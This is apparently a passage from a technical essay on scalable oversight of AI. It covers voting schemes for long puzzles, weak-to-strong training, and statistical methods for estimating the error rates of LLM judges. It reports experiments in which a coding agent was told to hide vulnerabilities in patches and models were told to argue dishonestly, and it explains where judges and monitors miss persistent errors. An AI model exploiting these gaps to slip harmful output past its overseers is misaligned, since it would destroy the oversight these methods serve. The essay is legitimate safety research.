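A much shorter puzzle defeated the same kind of voting. Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, tested models on Checkers Jumping, in which n red and n blue pieces on a single row have to swap sides. The solution takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves, or 195 when n is 13. They again put the strategy in the prompt and gave each move its own call. These are the percentages of runs that solved the puzzle:

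| Model | n | Moves | One call per move | Voting with a lead of three | LEAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 11 | 143 | 14 | 76 | 100 |
| o4-mini | 12 | 168 | 0 | 16 | 56 |
| o4-mini | 13 | 195 | 0 | 0 | 76 |
| GPT-5.2 | 15 | 255 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| GPT-5.2 | 16 | 288 | 4 | 96 | 100 |

GPT-5.2 with voting nearly always solved the puzzle with 288 moves but never solved the one with 255, so length can't explain the failures. The errors were concentrated on a few moves. On the Towers of Hanoi with up to 12 disks, o4-mini's error rate was at most 8% on every move. In Checkers Jumping, it was close to zero on most moves but above 50% on a few. If the model is wrong 60% of the time on a move, voting until one answer leads by three votes picks the right answer 23% of the time, and requiring a lead of ten reduces that to 2%.

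o4-mini made most of its errors when updating the board. When a piece joined a long row of the same colour, the model often left a piece out. The next call received only the faulty board, with nothing to show that a piece was missing, so the run couldn't recover.

Pushkin and Abbé's method, LEAD, restores some of this context. It collects several single-move votes and accepts the move if they all agree. If they don't, the model predicts eight moves at a time, starting from both the current position and the one before it. LEAD discards predictions that contradict moves already made, then takes a vote on the current move. A hard move is often easier to get right in the middle of a sequence. With n at 15, GPT-5.2 got its hardest move right 50% of the time when it started at that move, 74% when it started one move earlier, and 100% when it started two moves earlier.

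With n at 13, LEAD's extra predictions raised o4-mini's token use to about 7 million per attempt, compared with 1.5 million under ordinary voting. LEAD also relies on disagreement among votes to identify hard moves. When GPT-5.2 attempted the puzzle with n at 17, its votes agreed on a wrong move so often that Pushkin and Abbé had to raise the number of initial votes from 17 to 70.

The hard moves mostly differed from model to model, so a panel of different models might help here. This benefit may not carry over to judging, where models from different companies share many errors.

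### From puzzle moves to verdicts

Both puzzles are unusually well suited to voting. The developer knows the strategy and the size of each step in advance, can count identical answers by comparing text, and can estimate the model's error rate from known solutions. Meyerson and colleagues distinguish following a plan from finding one, and their main experiment tests only whether a model can follow one. In amplification, a model also has to choose the subquestions. Meyerson and colleagues report promising early results on multiplying large numbers with a system that votes on both how to split the problem and the answers, but multiplication still has a single right result.

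A judge's verdicts of "accept" or "reject" are as easy to count as puzzle moves. Written critiques are harder to count because two good ones may share hardly any words, so another model, which can also make mistakes, would have to decide whether they agree.

The larger difference is where the errors fall. Voting solved the Towers of Hanoi because the right move was the most likely answer at every step. But on a fifth of its items, the judge of coding criteria was wrong more often than right. If a conclusion needed ten of the judge's verdicts and hard items were scattered at random, all ten majority votes would be right only about 11% of the time. More calls to the judge would not fix this, though checking the hard items in a different way might help, as starting from an earlier move did in LEAD.

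### Whether training filters out the errors

Reinforcement learning may already provide some of this repair. Christiano argued that rare overseer failures barely change the average reward, but this holds only if the failures are spread thinly. If the overseer always fails on one kind of action, the reward for that action is entirely wrong, even if it makes up only 1% of cases. Christiano also acknowledged that if reinforcement learning can't solve the problem to arbitrary precision, the trained model may always have a small chance of making a bad decision, and amplification could then make that chance too large.

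Richard Möhn, with funding from Christiano, tested whether amplification needs an explicit repair step. Möhn started from a system that Christiano and colleagues had built for problems such as finding paths through a network. The overseer in that system consists of a coordinating program and the model calls it combines, and the model learns from the overseer's answers by supervised learning. When Möhn introduced failures into the overseer, the trained model became more reliable than the overseer.

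This is encouraging but weak evidence. Möhn used a tiny model and easy tasks to make the experiments run quickly, and wrote that the experiments yielded few insights. The other results either confirmed how the code worked or were useless because of experimental mistakes. Möhn planned to repeat the work with reinforcement learning, the case Christiano's argument is about, but left alignment research in 2020 before finishing that part.

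There is much more evidence from weak-to-strong training, which OpenAI researchers introduced in 2023. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, they trained a small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and trained a much stronger model on those labels. They measured how much of the gap between the weak model and a strong model trained on correct labels the student recovered:

(student − weak model) / (strong model with correct labels − weak model)

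On language tasks, a GPT-4 model trained on labels from a GPT-2-level model typically recovered about half the performance gap between the two. An extra training term that encouraged confident predictions raised this to nearly 80%. Recovery was much lower in reward modelling, the task closest to judging.

A student that recovers half the gap between the weak and strong models still makes many errors. Suppose the weak model is right 60% of the time and the strong model could reach 90%. Recovering half the gap would lower the error rate from 40% to 25%, and recovering 80% would lower it to 16%. Amplification with ten calls per answer needs training to remove more than nine tenths of the errors, and neither student comes close. The comparison is rough because some of these errors come from the limits of the strong model.

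Later papers examine which errors a student copies. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) lists three existing explanations for why students don't absorb all of their teacher's errors: the student has greater capacity than the teacher, its training penalizes complexity more strongly, or its training stops early. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2025) found that a student is more likely to beat its teacher when it comes close to the teacher's average prediction. Averaging removes errors that vary, but not those that are always in the same direction.

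Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, make the distinction exact for a simple class of students, whose predictions are the closest fit to the labels that a fixed set of features allows. The teacher's error splits into a part the student can represent with those features, e₁, and a part it can't, e₂. If A is the error the student would have with correct labels, the mean squared errors are

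teacher: ‖e₁‖² + ‖e₂‖²

student: A + ‖e₁‖²

The student filters out e₂ completely and copies e₁ in full, so it beats the teacher only if ‖e₂‖² is larger than A. In one of the paper's examples, two sets of teachers have the same average squared error of 5, but the student's error is 3 with one set and 6 with the other. The sets differ only in whether the teachers' largest error lies outside what the student can represent.

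By this account, a persistent error survives training if the student can learn the pattern behind it. A judge that gives extra credit for length will usually pass that bias on to the student, since length is easy to represent. The formula applies to students with fixed features, but fine-tuning a whole language model changes its features. OpenAI's larger students copied fewer mistakes even though they could presumably represent more of them. But the researchers warned that their experiments may be too favourable. Future models will probably have learned a lot about how people judge, which could make human errors easier to imitate than a small model's errors were for GPT-4.

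*Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) examines teachers and data with systematic biases, and proposes retraining the student on the examples it is most confident about. This should help if the student is unsure where the teacher was wrong. But a student that has learned the teacher's bias may be just as confident on those examples, and retraining would then reinforce the error. Comparing several teachers has a similar limit. Li and Cai show that disagreements between teachers reveal how their errors differ but not the error they all share. Finding the shared error requires some correct labels.

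## How to measure an overseer's error rates and set a limit

A developer can have a judge check thousands of outputs for failures, but the share it flags isn't the share that fails. When a positive verdict means "failure found", the TPR is the share of real failures that the judge flags and the FPR is the share of good outputs that it flags. (J is the same whichever verdict counts as positive.)

### Correcting the flagged share

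If a share θ of outputs fails, the judge flags a share p = TPR × θ + FPR × (1 − θ). Solving for θ gives

θ = (p − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction for screening tests in 1978, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for model judges. Suppose a judge with a TPR of 0.8 and an FPR of 0.1 flags 12% of outputs. The real failure rate is then 0.02/0.7, or 2.9%. If the FPR is actually 0.08 and the TPR is unchanged, the failure rate is 0.04/0.72, or 5.6%. If the FPR is 0.12, the failure rate is zero.

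Because the correction divides by J, it magnifies any mistake in p or the FPR, and more so when J is small. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the variance of the estimate as

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² FPR(1 − FPR)/m₀ + θ² TPR(1 − TPR)/m₁] / J²

where n is the number of outputs the judge checked, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of good and failing outputs with human labels. When failures are rare, almost all the uncertainty comes from the FPR. In the example, with 10,000 judged outputs and 100 human labels of each kind, the standard error is 4.2 points, which is more than the estimate itself. With 1,000 labelled good outputs it falls to 1.4 points. Lee and colleagues suggest labelling a small pilot set, then dividing the remaining labels according to the error rates it shows.

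To see the effect of J, suppose 5% of outputs fail, people have labelled 400 good and 100 failing ones, and the judge is equally likely to err on either kind:

| J | Standard error of the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.2 points |
| 0.6 | 3.2 points |
| 0.3 | 7.6 points |
| 0.1 | 24 points |

Labelling 500 random outputs and ignoring the judge would give a standard error of 1.0 point, so even the best judge in the table doesn't make the estimate more precise when used this way.

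The correction also fails if the error rates come from different outputs. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) measured GPT-5.4's error rates on 164 labelled pairs of review comments and applied them to 65,704 pairs, which assumes that the rates are the same throughout. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested the similar assumption that a judge's error rates are the same for every model it grades. On biology questions, Mistral Large had a J of 0.09 when grading Gemma 3 12B and 0.38 when grading Qwen 2.5 7B. These are the estimates of Gemma's lead in accuracy, which was really 4.8 points:

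| Method | Estimated lead, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Corrected with shared error rates | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Corrected with separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| Prediction-powered inference | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

Prediction-powered inference averages the human labels on a small sample, then adjusts that average by a multiple of the difference between the judge's average on all outputs and the judge's average on the sample. The multiple shrinks toward zero when the judge is uninformative, so a bad judge does less harm. Here it was the only method to show clearly that Gemma was ahead, but it overstated the lead.

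*Catching One in Five* (2026) examined a judge that caught about a fifth of the known kinds of fault and flagged none of the outputs in one batch. If the judge were known to flag 20% of the failures in such outputs, zero flags in 1,000 outputs would limit the failure rate to about 1.5%, with 95% confidence. But that 20% would have to come from human labels, so the paper is only slightly too strong in concluding that a flag rate of 0% puts no limit on the real failure rate without human labels.

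### A test with a controlled rate of false assurance

Before releasing a model, a developer may only need to know whether its failure rate is below some tolerance α. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, designed a test for this. People label a small set of outputs, which the judge also grades, to estimate its TPR and FPR. The judge then grades a much larger set. A model that fails at exactly the tolerated rate would have a flagged share of FPR + Jα, and the test subtracts a margin for sampling error. To limit the chance of passing an unacceptable model to 5%, the flagged share has to be below

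FPR + Jα − 1.645 × √[a(1 − a)/n + α² TPR(1 − TPR)/m₁ + (1 − α)² FPR(1 − FPR)/m₀]

where a stands for FPR + Jα. The margin grows when human labels are scarce, so the cost of scarce labels is that more good models fail the test. Suppose the tolerance is 5% and the model really fails 2% of the time. People label 500 outputs, including 10 failures, and the judge grades 10,000. The model's approximate chances of passing are:

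| Evidence | Chance of passing |
|---|---|
| The 500 human labels alone | 97% |
| Judge with TPR 0.8 and FPR 0.1, estimated from those labels | 41% |
| Judge with TPR 0.9 and FPR 0.05, estimated from those labels | 76% |
| Judge with TPR 0.8 and FPR 0.1, known exactly | Over 99% |

Feng and colleagues call the gap between estimated and known error rates the "Oracle Gap". They also prove that, with large samples, the judge improves on the human labels alone only if

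J² > [α² TPR(1 − TPR)/R + (1 − α)² FPR(1 − FPR)/(1 − R)] / [R(1 − R)]

where R is the real failure rate. For the judge with a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.05, J² is 0.72. The right-hand side is 0.54 if the tolerance is 25% and the model fails 15% of the time, but 2.8 in the example above. The judge therefore helps to check a loose standard but not a strict one.

In experiments on toxic comments and unsafe chatbot answers, the test did better than using human labels alone when the judge was accurate. Prediction-powered inference usually did even better, but no practical method matched a test with known error rates. The 5% limit is approximate, and Feng and colleagues warn that it may be less precise when failures are rare or there are very few labels. Using the same labels to choose and calibrate the judge also raises the rate of false assurance.

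A developer can narrow the gap by ruling out implausible error rates. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) estimates the failure rate together with the TPR and FPR, but keeps the TPR and FPR within ranges that the human labels make likely. This cut the mean squared error by up to about 9%. Estimating separate rates for different levels of judge confidence cut it by up to about 30%.

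### The limit on label savings

If a judge is no better than the model it grades, it can at most halve the number of human labels needed for a given precision, even with better statistics and however many outputs it grades. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved this in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*.

Suppose failures are rare, with a model failing on 5% of questions, and the judge's verdicts are also wrong on 5%. At best, the judge catches every failure and all its mistakes are false alarms, so it flags 10% of answers and half of those are fine. The squared correlation ρ² between verdicts and truth is then 0.47. Adding a judge's verdicts to human labels can multiply the effective number of labels by at most 1/(1 − ρ²), which is 1.9 here. If the judge instead misses half the failures and raises one false alarm for each miss, the factor is only 1.3.

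The proof covers methods that are unbiased, sample outputs at random and treat the judge as a black box. A judge that makes a fifth as many mistakes as the model could save up to a factor of ten, which is possible when checking an answer is much easier than producing it. In Dorner and colleagues' tests on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and on MT-Bench, the factor stayed below two except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Letting the judge report probabilities instead of verdicts raised the factor slightly above two for one stronger model.

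A judge that agrees with people 95% of the time can still rank two models in the wrong order. It can overrate one by five points and underrate the other by five, so its raw scores reliably rank only models that differ by more than ten points.

### Measurements for each kind of error

An overall error rate doesn't tell a developer whether to call the judge again, replace it or retrain it. Other measurements help to separate the causes:

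| Measurement | What it reveals | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating the same call | Random error | Errors the judge makes every time |
| Reordering or rewording the item | Errors tied to position or wording | Errors that survive every version |
| Planting known mistakes | Kinds of failure the judge overlooks | Kinds nobody planted, and false alarms |
| Adding a judge of different origin | Errors peculiar to one judge | Shared errors |
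| Labelling new outputs after training | Errors the policy has begun to exploit | Rare errors, and those the labellers also make |

Storing only one verdict per item hides random error. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) did this in its main experiments, then calculated the judge's underlying probabilities. On 43% of pairs, the judge had a 20% to 80% chance of preferring a given item.

Planted mistakes measure the TPR directly. If a judge catches all 60 planted mistakes of one kind, its TPR for that kind is probably at least 95%. Dishonest arguments can be planted too. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) instructs a model to argue for the right answer and then for a wrong one, and compares the probabilities the judge gives the two answers. If the judge gives the right answer a probability of 0.8 after the honest argument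 and the wrong answer 0.6 after the dishonest one, honesty has an advantage of ln(0.8) − ln(0.6), or 0.29. Accuracy alone can mislead, because a judge that accepts every argument looks accurate as long as models are mostly honest. This measure gives such a judge a score of zero.

In a small experiment with 100 arithmetic problems and GPT-4o mini as judge, debate gave honesty the largest advantage. Consultancy did worse than letting the judge answer alone. The method requires models that lie convincingly when told to and questions with known answers.

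A second judge should come from a different company than the first, although judges from different companies still share many errors. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) used one model family for all its agents and judges, and acknowledges that its results can't separate that family's faults from the faults of model judges in general.

Error rates measured before training may not hold afterwards, because training changes the outputs. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2026) treats "future-proofing" as a separate property for developers to test. People should label a new sample after training and include outputs that the judge accepts, because exploited errors appear there. If they check 300 accepted outputs and find no failures, the failure rate among all accepted outputs is probably below 1%. But a kind of failure that occurs in 0.1% of accepted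 outputs has a 74% chance of not appearing in the sample, and further training can make it common.

### From a bound on error to a safety margin

A developer who knows only a range for each error rate can set a limit for the worst case. Suppose the TPR is at least 0.75 and the FPR at least 0.08. A model that fails 5% of the time would then be flagged at least 0.75 × 0.05 + 0.08 × 0.95, or 11.35%, of the time, so any flagged share below that keeps failures under 5%. Point estimates of 0.8 and 0.1 would give a limit of 13.5%, so using the worst case adds a safety margin of about 2 percentage points. But if the FPR is really 0.12, a model that never fails would still be flagged about 12% of the time and would usually exceed the stricter limit.

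*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) derives a similar margin for an agent that chooses among actions, one of which is a safe default such as doing nothing. Several overseers score every action. An action's penalty is the sum of the differences between its scores and the default's, and the agent picks the action with the highest utility minus λ times the penalty. Let B be the most utility any action can gain over the default, and κ the smallest penalty of any harmful action. If λ is at least B/κ, the agent never picks a harmful action.

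Now suppose the overseers' scores are wrong by at most σ in total. Both the action's scores and the default's can be wrong, so a penalty can be off by 2σ. The safe setting becomes

λ ≥ B / (κ − 2σ)

where κ is now the smallest penalty that error-free scores would give a harmful action. If B and κ are both 1, an error of 0.2 raises the safe λ from 1 to 1.67, and an error of 0.4 raises it to 5. At 0.5 the formula no longer gives a safe setting. A higher λ also blocks more harmless actions.

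This bound allows persistent errors, but it has to hold for every action. If the overseers score even one harmful action exactly like the default, its penalty is zero and no λ is guaranteed to block it. A low average error rate therefore can't provide this safety margin.

Overman and Bayati's algorithm doesn't require values for κ or σ. It raises λ after a harmful action and lowers it after a safe one, which keeps the long-run rate of harm near a chosen target. They tested it on 300 software issues and told a coding agent to hide a vulnerability in its most thorough patch about half the time. With a target of 5%, the system chose a vulnerable patch 5.0% of the time and solved 14.3% of the issues. Always choosing the most thorough patch solved 29.0%, but 55.0% of those patches were vulnerable.

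In that experiment the algorithm knew which patches were vulnerable. If a judge has to report the harm instead, random errors average out over time, but a persistent error can raise the long-run harm rate by its full size. With a target of 5% and reports that are always three percentage points too low, the real rate could reach 8%. The method also controls only an average, and Overman and Bayati say it is poorly suited to very rare catastrophes.

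### When nobody knows the right answer

Without correct labels, we can infer little about the failure rate from the share of outputs a judge flags. If a judge flags 12% of outputs, the model may have no failures and the judge an FPR of 0.12. The same share could also mean that 15% of outputs are failures and the judge catches 80% of them with no false alarms.

If two judges disagree on 10% of accept-or-reject verdicts, one of them is wrong each time, so their error rates add up to at least 10%. That is a minimum, but a developer needs a maximum to show that a judge is good enough. Agreement can't provide one because both judges may be wrong on the same cases.

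You can estimate how many faults two judges both missed from how many they both found, just as ecologists estimate the size of an animal population from how many animals turn up in both of two separate catches. Suppose one judge finds 40 real faults, another finds 30, and 20 are on both lists. If the judges work independently, there are about 40 × 30/20 = 60 faults in total, and they have found 50 of them. But if there are 30 more faults that neither judge can detect, the lists are the same and the estimate is still 60.

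A larger or more expert team can label a sample, as Irving suggested for debate, but it may make some of the same errors as the judge. Suppose a sample of 1,000 outputs contains 50 failures and the judge flags 30 of them, a TPR of 60%. If the team finds only 35 of the failures, including the judge's 30, the judge's TPR appears to be 86%. The problem is worse when a model supplies the labels, as in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, where human experts scored 15 of 54 code directories and a model calibrated on those scores labelled the other 39.

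Some outcomes become known only later, for example when someone discovers a hidden vulnerability. Overman and Bayati prove that if every outcome is known within D decisions, the delay adds at most D/t to their limit on the average rate of harm after t decisions. With a delay of 1,000 decisions, that is at most ten percentage points after 10,000 decisions and one point after 100,000. The guarantee is therefore weaker early on, and it doesn't cover failures that nobody discovers.
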